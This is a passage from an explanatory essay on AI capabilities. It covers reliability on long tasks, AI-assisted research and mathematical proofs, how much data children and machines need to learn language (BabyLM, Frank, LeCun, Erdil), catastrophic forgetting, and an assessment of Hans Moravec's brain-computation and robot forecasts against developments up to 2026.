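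Success half the time is not reliable, and in the 2025 paper the tasks that a model could finish 80 per cent of the time were only about a fifth as long. The tasks were also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and usually automatic scoring.

By November 2026, METR had used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

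Anthropic has tried to measure that help directly. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the exact figure is hard to trust, but rating errors alone could not easily produce so steep a rise.

### Judgement without a quick check

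Observers disagree about how far these abilities extend to work that nobody can check quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary". Williams takes this idea seriously, but also suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The way the proofs came about is a good argument for the first view. Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't judge whether a half-formed idea is worth pursuing. The agents had to choose among such ideas constantly during the 88 hours of work on Navier–Stokes, although people helped share the better ones. AI research also involves deciding which experiments to run, and Claude's growing share of that work suggests that some of this judgement carries over.

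The other side can point to the poor quality of AI's mathematical writing. Readability can't be checked automatically, and the same kind of system that found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced a quarter of a million useless pages when asked for a readable explanation. Buckmaster apologised that one of the pair's September papers was "AI slop". Rumours had forced the two to publish early, which explains some of the poor writing. Their November paper on the Euler equations, written with a third mathematician and a lot of help from AI, is readable.

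Software shows the same gap between passing a check and doing good work. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was usable as it stood, because it lacked documentation, proper tests or clean structure. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is out of date, but the gap may remain because reinforcement learning still gives the clearest signal where a program can score the result.

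## How much experience children, animals and machines need

A machine can match a person's skill but need far more experience to acquire it. AlphaGo, for example, learned from at least 2,000 times as many games as Lee Sedol had played. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and in most comparisons children and animals are still more sample-efficient than machines.

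### Words heard and words read

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to figures used in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), or between 20 and 70 million by the age of ten. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a wider range, from about 100,000 words a month where adults say little to about a million where they talk a lot. At those rates, a ten-year-old has heard between 12 and 120 million words. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three published ranges for five-year-olds, the widest of which is 6 to 60 million.

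Companies measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token of English averages about three-quarters of a word. LeCun puts a typical training set at about 20 trillion tokens, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). That is about 15 trillion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 100,000 years to get through them. The table compares four training sets with a child who has heard 50 million words by the age of ten:

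| Model | Training text | Words per word the child has heard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens | 7,500 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion tokens | 21,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens | 540,000 |
| Typical large model, by LeCun's figure | 20 trillion tokens | 300,000 |

With Frank's highest and lowest figures for the child, the last ratio would be 125,000 or 1.25 million.

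These ratios exaggerate the difference in one respect, because the models also learn things a ten-year-old doesn't, including dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. A fairer comparison would test how well a model learns a single language from as many words as a child hears.

### The BabyLM competitions

BabyLM, a yearly competition first held in 2023, tests how well language models learn from about as much language as a child encounters. One of its two main tracks allows 10 million words of training text, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. The other allows 100 million, a generous estimate of what a child has heard by age twelve. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simplified Wikipedia articles.

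The best-known of its tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Individual people score nearly 90 per cent.

The winners of the first round did better on the competition's tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that in 2024 a model called GPT-BERT scored 81 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. So a network can learn most of the grammar in this test from about as many words as a child hears.

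But the models did much worse on some rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, a child has to move "can" to the front and leave "is" in place. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words scored barely above chance on questions like this, and more text hardly helped. Children reach roughly adult grammar by about age five, after some 50 million words.

Many of the models had also been trained on the same text dozens of times. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text, which still lets a model with a budget of 100 million words train on a billion words in total. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no new entry on the 100-million-word track beat the 2024 method on the language tests. The best new entry averaged 58.4, while the 2024 method, retrained under the new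 limit, averaged 63.0.

The 2026 round added Dutch and Chinese. On 6 May the best English BLiMP score for a model trained on about 100 million words was 80.75 per cent, still below the 2024 score, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). On the 10-million-word track, the leader on 8 September was a model that an AI research system at Zhejiang University had developed largely on its own. It averaged 42.25 over nine measures, against 41.80 for the best rival team, according to Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. On questions about everyday physical actions, the leading models scored between 36 and 41 per cent, close to the 37.5 per cent expected from guessing.

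### Children get faster at learning words

The competitions have produced little evidence that the gap exists because adults speak to children in a way that makes language easy to learn. Bazin and colleagues found that models of the same design did equally well on BLiMP whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Training models on simple sentences first hasn't reliably helped either.

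Another possibility is that children become better learners as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged between 8 and 36 months. In the model that fitted best, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age t as

t^κ

If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and a child's odds of saying the word would rise by 10 per cent between 20 and 22 months. The fitted values of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at the lowest value, the odds at 22 months are 2.7 times as high as at 20 months. Language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of conversation with children had a κ of about 1.

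A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" a day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank suggests that children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words, but their brains are also maturing, and the parents' reports cannot separate the two effects. Some of the rise may also come from better control of the mouth and tongue. The contrast with machines may not hold for every kind of network. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports on a network trained on audio recordings of infants' surroundings, whose vocabulary grew much as real children's did.

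### Sight, touch and inborn structure

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which gives about 115 terabytes of visual data. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each has taken in about 90 terabytes, slightly less than the child by this measure. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

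The calculation usefully corrects the word counts, but it cannot explain how children learn language from so few words. Most of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, so there may be much less to learn from a megabyte of vision than from a megabyte of text. Children blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, though they can still learn from hearing, touch and conversation.

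BabyLM has a track for models that learn from pictures as well as text. In 2025 its standard models for this track, trained half on plain text and half on captioned pictures, averaged about 55 on the language tests, well below the 63.0 of the best text-only model. The only new entry did worse. This is weak evidence against the importance of the senses, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a parent naming the cup that a child is holding.

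Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) came closer to a child's experience by using 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. Their network turned each video frame and each transcribed sentence into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for a frame and a sentence more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they had not.

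The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the boy's videos. It picked the right frame 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. A network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web scored 67 per cent. But when the pictures showed unfamiliar examples of the objects on a plain background, the score of the network trained on the boy's videos fell to 35 per cent. The study shows that a learner with no built-in knowledge of language can link some words to objects using very little experience. *A camera wearing baby taught an AI to learn words*, a magazine article on the study, goes too far in describing it as a demonstration that machines can learn similarly to people, because the network received its sentences already divided into words and learned mostly to recognise things in the boy's own home.

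Honeybees can learn a visual rule from even less experience. Martin Giurfa and colleagues (2001) showed bees a colour at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and put sugar in the arm marked with the same colour. After about 60 visits the bees usually chose correctly. The researchers then replaced the colours with striped patterns that were new to the bees. The bees still picked the matching pattern in roughly seven choices out of ten, so they had learned something like "choose the same one again".

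In 2018 Junkyung Kim and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks had trouble with this kind of rule even after training on far more examples. Five years later Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues trained networks that did apply the rule to new kinds of picture. The best of them had learned from the same 400 million captioned pictures before starting the task. A bee also enters the maze with weeks of experience and a brain that evolution has shaped for finding flowers.

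Newly hatched animals make it easier to judge how much of an ability comes from experience. Justin Wood (2013) raised chicks in boxes where the only object they could see was a figure on a screen, turning through a small range of angles. The chicks could later recognise it from angles they had never seen. Genes cannot specify every connection in a brain, but they can evidently set up a visual system that learns a great deal from seeing one object.

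### Computation over thirty years

The brain may also use less computation than training a large model requires. Erdil starts from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so by the age of thirty a brain has performed the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to produce the output and four to work out the adjustments. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

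6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about four times the top of Erdil's range for the brain. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or between 50 and 5,000 times as much computation as thirty years of brain activity. That is one of the largest training runs with a public estimate. Most companies no longer publish the figures needed for this calculation, and some later runs have probably been larger.

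Erdil attributes an AI system's performance to computation, data and algorithms. If a model has more computation and data than a person and still does worse, the person's brain must have better algorithms, in a broad sense that includes the brain's structure at birth. Only part of a brain's activity involves language, so comparing totals understates the brain's advantage.

The strength of the argument depends on the task. When Erdil made it in December 2024, he wrote that algorithms as good as the brain's would already have produced superhuman AI. Machines have since proved theorems that no one had been able to prove, so their results in mathematics are no longer evidence that the brain's methods are better, although mathematicians still learn from far fewer examples. Robots handle objects worse than children do, but they have had much less relevant practice, so a shortage of data could explain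 some of the difference. The argument is clearest for language, because children acquire nearly all of the grammar from a small fraction of the data that machines use.

Erdil thinks the brain's better algorithms may involve using only a few of its synapses at a time and generating some of its own training data. If the brain used all of its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses for every example, as a simple artificial network does, 10²³ FLOP would be enough for only one example every six seconds over thirty years. Erdil's proposal is speculative, and companies have had little reason to test such ideas on large models while they could easily get more text.

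### Why new training can erase old skills

People can learn tennis without forgetting how to ride a bicycle. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so helping somebody with a project for a week does not change them. The software around the model can save notes and put them into later prompts, as it did for the models that practised controlling a simulated humanoid. The model is still at a disadvantage, much like a new employee who could remember the job only by rereading notes every morning.

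Companies could keep training a model on its new experience, but this tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it soon lost most of what it had learned about adding one.

Learning a new task can weaken an old skill because different skills share the same parameters. Suppose a unit adds up its weighted inputs, and both weights are 0.5. It correctly answers 1 when both inputs are 1. Training it to answer 0 when only the first input is 1 reduces the first weight to 0 but leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is 0. The unit now does the new task, but its answer to the old one has fallen to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would be right for both tasks, but training on the new examples alone doesn't raise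 the second weight.

The simplest way to keep a neural network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones is to mix old examples with the new ones. Brains may do something similar. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton (1994) found that neurons that had been active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. Another method is to make the parameters that mattered most for old tasks harder to change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind used this method in 2017 to train one network on ten Atari games in turn, though it did not play them as well as ten separate networks did.

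Recent work has reduced forgetting in language models without solving it:

- **Changing fewer parameters.** Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on older general knowledge. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training. It fell by only 11 per cent when they gave the model a large store of memory entries and updated just the ones most specific to the new facts.
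- **Learning from the model's own attempts.** Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning erased less than imitating supplied answers, for the same gain on the new task. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, so it changes the model's behaviour less.
- **Holding old predictions steady.** Yang and colleagues gave a BabyLM model extra training on selected words while keeping its predictions on ordinary text close to what they had been. Two models trained this way both did better overall than one that simply continued training, though the gain was small.

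Yang and colleagues also found that a network could recover its score on familiar examples and still fail to apply the same skill to new ones. A test that reuses old questions may therefore miss some of what a model has forgotten.

### Learning from a prompt, and copying

A model can learn quickly from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, so it needed about as much Kalamang as the person did.

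But a model can do this only after a great deal of earlier training. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt, and cited evidence that the mechanism behind this ability appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Frank pointed out in 2023 that even a child who has heard few words, perhaps 6 million by age five, can learn the rules of a new board game. A model also loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless the software saves it.

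Unlike an animal's brain, a trained model can be copied, so a company has to train it only once, whereas every child has to learn to talk from the beginning. If a model is trained on 15 trillion words and a million copies run at once, the training comes to 15 million words per copy, less than many children have heard by the age of five. Copying makes poor sample efficiency much less of a handicap for skills that everyone needs and that people have recorded extensively. It helps less with knowledge that can be learned in only one place, such as where a family keeps its dishes.

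## Moravec's forecasts from brain size, checked in 2026

In 1998 Moravec predicted that large computers at a factory would do most of a robot's learning, and that every robot sold would carry a copy of the results. This was part of a larger forecast. He estimated how much computing a human or animal brain does, worked out when a computer that powerful would be cheap, and concluded that robots would then do roughly what that human or animal does. He gave dates and speeds, so one can check his forecasts for computers and for robots separately.

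### From the retina to the brain

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec started from it because biologists understood it unusually well and because robot vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. His estimate has three steps:

1. A million patches, each reporting about ten times a second, make 10 million detections a second.
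2. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina is therefore worth 10 million × 100, or a billion, instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth 1,000 × 100,000, or 100 million, MIPS.

The first step assumes that the retina only detects edges and movement, which leaves out its adjustment to light levels from starlight to full sun. Biologists also now distinguish around 20 kinds of output cell, so 10 million simple detections probably understate the retina's work. The second step assumes that programmers had found an efficient method, since a more efficient program would lower the estimate of the retina's MIPS. The third assumes that every part of the brain does as much computing per gram as the retina. Moravec called this a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until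 something better came along.

Moravec's inputs also changed from paper to paper. In 1998 he described the retina as less than a centimetre square. In *Rise of the Robots*, a December 1999 article, he made it two centimetres across but counted only a layer of circuitry a tenth of a millimetre thick. He put the weight of this layer at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times that. A year later he raised the number of instructions needed for one detection from 100 to "a few hundred". Using 300 would raise the estimate for the brain to 225 million MIPS, but he kept his total just under 100 million. Anatomists put the area of a human retina at about 11 square centimetres, much more than either of his figures. A layer of that area and thickness would weigh about 0.11 grams, which at 100 instructions per detection would lower the estimate for the brain to about 14 million MIPS.

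Moravec also changed his method of scaling. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled getting about 1 million MIPS in the early 1970s by counting switching operations in the brain. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 million. He later scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 million.

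These differences have little effect on forecast dates. If computers double in speed every one to two years, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only three to seven years. The differences matter more for judging which animal a particular robot has matched.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

If robots mainly lacked computing power, it was odd that they had improved so little while computers improved so much. By Moravec's reckoning, computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990. His explanation was that AI researchers kept replacing their machines with cheaper ones instead of faster ones. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, gives the prices:

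| Period | Machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Supercomputer | $10 million | About 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | Large shared computer | $1 million | About 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Minicomputer | $100,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990s | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS in 1993, over 100 in 1997 |

One reason was that American defence funding for AI, which had grown after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, shrank after the Vietnam War and had to be shared among more research groups. Many researchers also thought they already had enough computing power. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and supervised Moravec at Stanford, argued that existing computers were sufficient and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs.

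As research computers became faster, programs gained several long-awaited abilities. At about 10 MIPS, they could use hand-made descriptions of letter shapes to read most printed text. At 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The program that steered a car across the United States in 1995 ran on a 25-MIPS laptop.

The timing fits Moravec's explanation, but researchers also found better methods in those years, so the timing alone cannot show how much faster computers contributed. AlexNet is stronger evidence because it differed from the networks of 1989 mainly in being larger, training on more pictures and running on faster chips.

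### Bacteria, slugs and guppies

Moravec ranked the robots of the past fifty years by the living things they resembled:

| Date | Machine | What it did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1950 | Grey Walter's "tortoises", with two vacuum-tube amplifiers each | Circled a lighted hutch and went in to recharge | Bacteria |
| Early 1960s | The Johns Hopkins "Beast", with several dozen transistors | Patrolled corridors and plugged itself into wall sockets | *Paramecium*, a large single-celled organism |
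| About 1970 | Shakey and an early version of the Cart | Found large blocks (Shakey) or followed white lines (the Cart) | The first animals with nervous systems |
| 1980 | The Cart with stereo vision | Got through obstacle courses, slowly | A slug |
| Early 1990s | Research robots with 10 MIPS | Mapped corridors as they moved | The tiniest fish, or a middling insect |
| 2000 | His laboratory's mapping program, with 1,000 MIPS | Built detailed three-dimensional maps of rooms | A guppy |

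The ranking mixes two standards: what a machine does and how fast it computes. The tortoises count as bacteria because they behaved a little like bacteria that swim towards light. The mapping program counts as a guppy mainly because it ran at 1,000 MIPS, although a guppy also finds food, escapes from predators and courts other guppies. If speed alone decides the rank, a robot moves up whenever it gets a faster computer, even if it can do nothing new.

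Moravec's estimate for the human brain works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. At that rate, the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* are equivalent to about 0.3 MIPS, less than the research computers of the 1970s had, yet no program reproduces the worm's full behaviour. This does not quite refute Moravec, who said that 1,000 instructions per second was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, and that the figure was for efficient programs doing the work of groups of about a thousand neurons. But it does show that computers can reach his estimate for an animal without anyone knowing how to write the program.

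### The robot timetable

From this scale Moravec derived four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines about as big as a person. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, gave each generation about a decade. The table combines that spacing with the speeds he published in 1999 and 2000:

| Robot | Speed | Due | Main new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 5,000 MIPS | 2010 | Almost any simple chore, by following a fixed program |
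| Mouse-like | 100,000 MIPS | About 2020 | Learning on the job from success and failure |
| Monkey-like | 5 million MIPS | About 2030 | Rehearsing tasks in simulation and imitating people |
| Human-like | 100 million MIPS | 2040 | Abstract reasoning |

The speeds Moravec gave in 1994 were lower, at 1,000, 30,000, 1 million and 30 million MIPS. He compared a 1,000-MIPS computer to a reptile in 1994 but only to a guppy by 1999.

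### The computers came on time

Moravec expected 100 million MIPS to reach home computers before 2030, and he thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Shops have often charged more, and the price does not include the rest of the computer. The card can perform about 105 trillion floating-point operations per second. If each operation counts as one instruction, that is 105 million MIPS, very close to Moravec's figure.

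His earlier, lower target was met much sooner. In the 1980s he had predicted that 10 million MIPS (10 trillion instructions per second) would cost $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. Foresight Institute (2009) reported that a couple of trillion FLOP/s already cost roughly $500. At that price, 10 trillion FLOP/s would have cost about $2,500.

But instructions and FLOPs are not equivalent. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, and it is much slower when each step depends on the result of the last. An ordinary processor with 16 cores, each completing three instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, would run at 240,000 MIPS, or about 1/400 of Moravec's figure for the brain. The graphics card is the fairer comparison for finding edges at a million points and for running a neural network, but the ordinary processor may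 be fairer for other kinds of program.

*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list written for a journalist who was about to interview him, calls his hardware forecast "remarkably accurate". A second set of questions on the same page, suggested by the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, includes which part of the forecast was "accidentally right". That part may be the speed of progress, because of graphics cards. Moravec had plotted the progress of general-purpose computers, but from the 1,000 MIPS of a good personal computer in 2000, ordinary processors have doubled in speed only about every three years. Graphics cards, which companies developed mainly for video games, bring the doubling time down to 18 months.

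Memory fell far behind Moravec's forecast. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, which makes 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers had kept to about that ratio for decades. A home computer with an RTX 5090 matches his estimate of the brain's speed, but the card has only about 32,000 megabytes of memory, roughly 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain.

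### Later estimates of the brain's computing power

The most thorough later estimate is much less certain than Moravec's round number. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one Carlsmith trusts most starts from the synapses:

- The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
- On average, each passes on a pulse somewhere between once a second and once every ten seconds, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses a second.
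- Reproducing the effect of one pulse might take between 1 and 100 FLOP.

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and less than 10 per cent likely that a computer would need more than 10²¹. If an instruction counts as one FLOP, Moravec's figure is 10¹⁴, somewhat towards the low end of the first range. It is also the bottom of the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ range that Erdil used to compare brains with the training of language models.

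Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates from the retina, partly because nobody knows how much computation is needed to reproduce everything a retina does, and the rest of the brain may work differently. Neurons may also be more complicated than these calculations assume. David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network seven layers deep to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 20 million times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence, because a smaller network might have done as well and a machine may not need to predict every pulse to do what a brain does.

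All these figures concern the power needed to run a suitable program, if someone had one.

### The robots came late

**The lizard, due in 2010.** Moravec expected robots that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. One of the most capable robots of 2010 was PR2, a $400,000 two-armed research robot on wheels, made by the Californian company Willow Garage. Its 16 processor cores could run at tens of thousands of MIPS, several times what he had said such a robot would need. Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed it to fold towels it had not seen before, and it folded all 50, taking about 25 minutes each. The result was impressive for its time, but PR2 was still far from being a robot that could do almost any simple chore.

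Moravec was much closer with the vacuum cleaner. He imagined a machine that would fit under some furniture, learn its way around a home, and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. The first Roomba, in 2002, wandered at random. By 2018 its maker was selling a model that did everything Moravec had described.

The lizard-like robot that Moravec forecast is now at least 16 years late. In September 2026, Figure's humanoid still failed at almost half of its jobs in unfamiliar homes, and the more reliable robots available to customers mainly folded items.

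Moravec expected mouse-level robots by about 2020 and said they would learn from their own mistakes at work. His example was a robot that keeps banging its elbow while cooking beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen and gradually learns to chop with its other hand. By 2020 reinforcement learning worked much as he had described. But robots such as OpenAI's cube-turning hand learned in simulation beforehand, and most robots still do not improve much while working in their owner's kitchen.

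Moravec expected monkey-level robots in about 2030. Robots already learn by imitating people and, at least for walking, by rehearsing in simulation. He thought that thousands of programmers would have to build simulations of physical things, their uses and people's feelings. With these, a robot could explain that it had put candles on the table because its owner liked candlelit dinners. Language models can already give such explanations, without anyone having programmed dinner customs into them. Setting the table in an unfamiliar house is still harder for a robot. Some of the abilities he forecast for this generation have arrived early, but others may well arrive after 2030.

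### Reasoning did not wait for robots

Moravec forecast that a human-like robot would arrive in 2040, combining a robot's knowledge of the physical world with programs that reason. Very high-level reasoning came first. Claude and Alpöge had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, when robots still could not do a full load of laundry.

In 1991 Moravec predicted that reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" in 40 years. In mathematics, they reached that level only a few years earlier than he predicted. He expected a separate industry to develop them while roboticists worked on perception and movement, and he expected the combination of these abilities, rather than reasoning itself, to come last.

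He also compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess were in the foothills, and "locomotion", "hand-eye coordination" and "social interaction" were mountain peaks. Computers reached theorem proving before hand-eye coordination, as he expected. But the abilities he placed on the peaks turned out to differ greatly in how hard they are for machines. Machines can now hold long conversations and run a half-marathon faster than any person, but they still have trouble handling a wet glass.

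Moravec was most wrong about how the abilities would arise. He thought reasoning programs would descend from the theorem provers and expert systems of the time, and that a robot's simulator would connect their symbols to real things. Language models instead got much of their knowledge of real things from text. In 1991 he listed "neural nets" and "massive parallelism" among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems, but today's systems are neural networks running on massively parallel chips.

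Moravec, 77, said in an interview described in Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) that AI was broadly on the track he had predicted. But he had expected programmers to build advanced AI from modules with particular functions, not to train networks that learn their abilities from data. He was also surprised by how soon such networks could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation.

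### The cost of training

Learning abilities from data takes far more computing than using them, and Moravec based his timetable on the computing needed to use them. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a 2015 image network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A computer just fast enough to classify ten pictures a second would have needed about three years to train it.

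For language models the difference is much larger. According to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, leading models take around 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A computer running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Moravec's estimate for the human brain, would need more than 30,000 years to do that. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own, but such a computer would still take about 30 years.

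The date when $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a brain's was a poor guide to when machines would have a brain's abilities. Companies built systems that were highly capable in language and mathematics by spending far more than $1,000 on training, and the text they needed was already on the web. There was no comparable collection of recorded movements for training robots. This helps explain why reasoning came so early and household robots so late, even though both could use the same chips.

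In 1999 Moravec also said that he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after they had enough computer power to match the whole brain. Computers are now fast enough by his measure, but robots still handle objects much worse under their own programs than when people operate them by remote control. Figure raised its success rate in unfamiliar homes from 8 to 56 per cent just by adding recordings of people to the training, which suggests that robots have mostly lacked suitable experience. It gives little reason to think that brains have some ability that computers can never have.

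## The speed of machine progress compared with evolution

Moravec expected robots to go through much the same stages as animals, but far faster. In December 2000 he wrote that engineers seemed to be "re-evolving mind (in a fashion)" about ten million times as fast as nature had evolved it. His arithmetic is roughly right, but it compares the number of neurons in animals with the amount of memory in computers. Comparing how long particular skills took to develop gives ratios from about a thousand to about ten million.

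### Neurons and bits

Moravec noted when large nervous systems reached a given number of neurons and when common large computers reached about the same number of bits (0s or 1s) of memory. The last column of the table shows how many years evolution took to get from the previous row to the current one, divided by how many years computers took.

| Animals | Neurons, or bits | Animals: years ago | Computers: date | Speed-up since previous row |
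|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | A few hundred | 570 million | 1940 | – |
| Earliest vertebrates | 100,000 | 470 million | 1955 | 7 million |
| Amphibians | A few million | 370 million | 1965 | 10 million |
| Small mammals | Hundreds of millions | 220 million | 1985 | 8 million |
| Small primates | Several billion | 65 million | 1995 | 16 million |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 million | 2000 | 7 million |
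| People | 100 billion | Present | 2005 (forecast) | 6 million |

Over the whole table, evolution took 570 million years and computers took 65, a ratio of 8.8 million. The forecast in the last row was too early, because home computers did not usually have a hundred billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of memory until around 2020. With 2020 as the last date, the ratio is 7.1 million, still close to ten million.

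Moravec thought a steady engineering effort could make robots exponentially more complex, because evolution had tried out new designs at a roughly steady rate while brains grew exponentially. He also expected engineers to have an easier task than evolution, since they could use the history of vertebrates as a guide.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Memory is a poor measure of ability. The table puts the large computers of 1985 level with the first small mammals, but at about that time the robot Neptune needed up to an hour to cross a room.

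Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary, but said a different match would not change the rate. This is true if memory grows steadily. If each neuron counted as 1,000 bits, every computer date would move later by about the same number of years, so the gaps between them would stay the same.

The comparison depends more on whether a tenfold increase in bits counts as the same amount of progress as a tenfold increase in neurons. Nervous systems grew from a few hundred neurons to 100 billion, about 8.5 orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase took about 67 million years. Computers took 7.6 years for each tenfold increase in memory, a ratio of about 8.8 million to one. If a hundredfold increase in memory equalled a tenfold increase in neurons, the ratio would halve to 4.4 million. Nobody knows how much memory growth equals a given growth in neurons, or whether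 the two can be equated.

The record is also selective. Moravec deliberately followed the upper limit of complexity, because new designs are as likely to be simpler as more complex. Most animals have stayed small, and *C. elegans* still has only 302 neurons. But he did not follow the upper limit consistently. He mentioned that dinosaurs living alongside the early mammals had several billion neurons, then used the mammals in his comparison. If dinosaurs replace the mammals in the row for 220 million years ago, the speed-up is 5 million for the stage before dinosaurs and 38 million for the stage from dinosaurs to apes. The second figure is higher because the largest brains grew little for more than 100 million years.

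The choice of computers is just as flexible. Moravec began with some of the few computers in existence and ended with personal computers. The Cray-2 supercomputer had about 17 billion bits of memory in 1985, close to the number he gave for apes. That was 15 years before the date in his table.

### Counting the years each skill took

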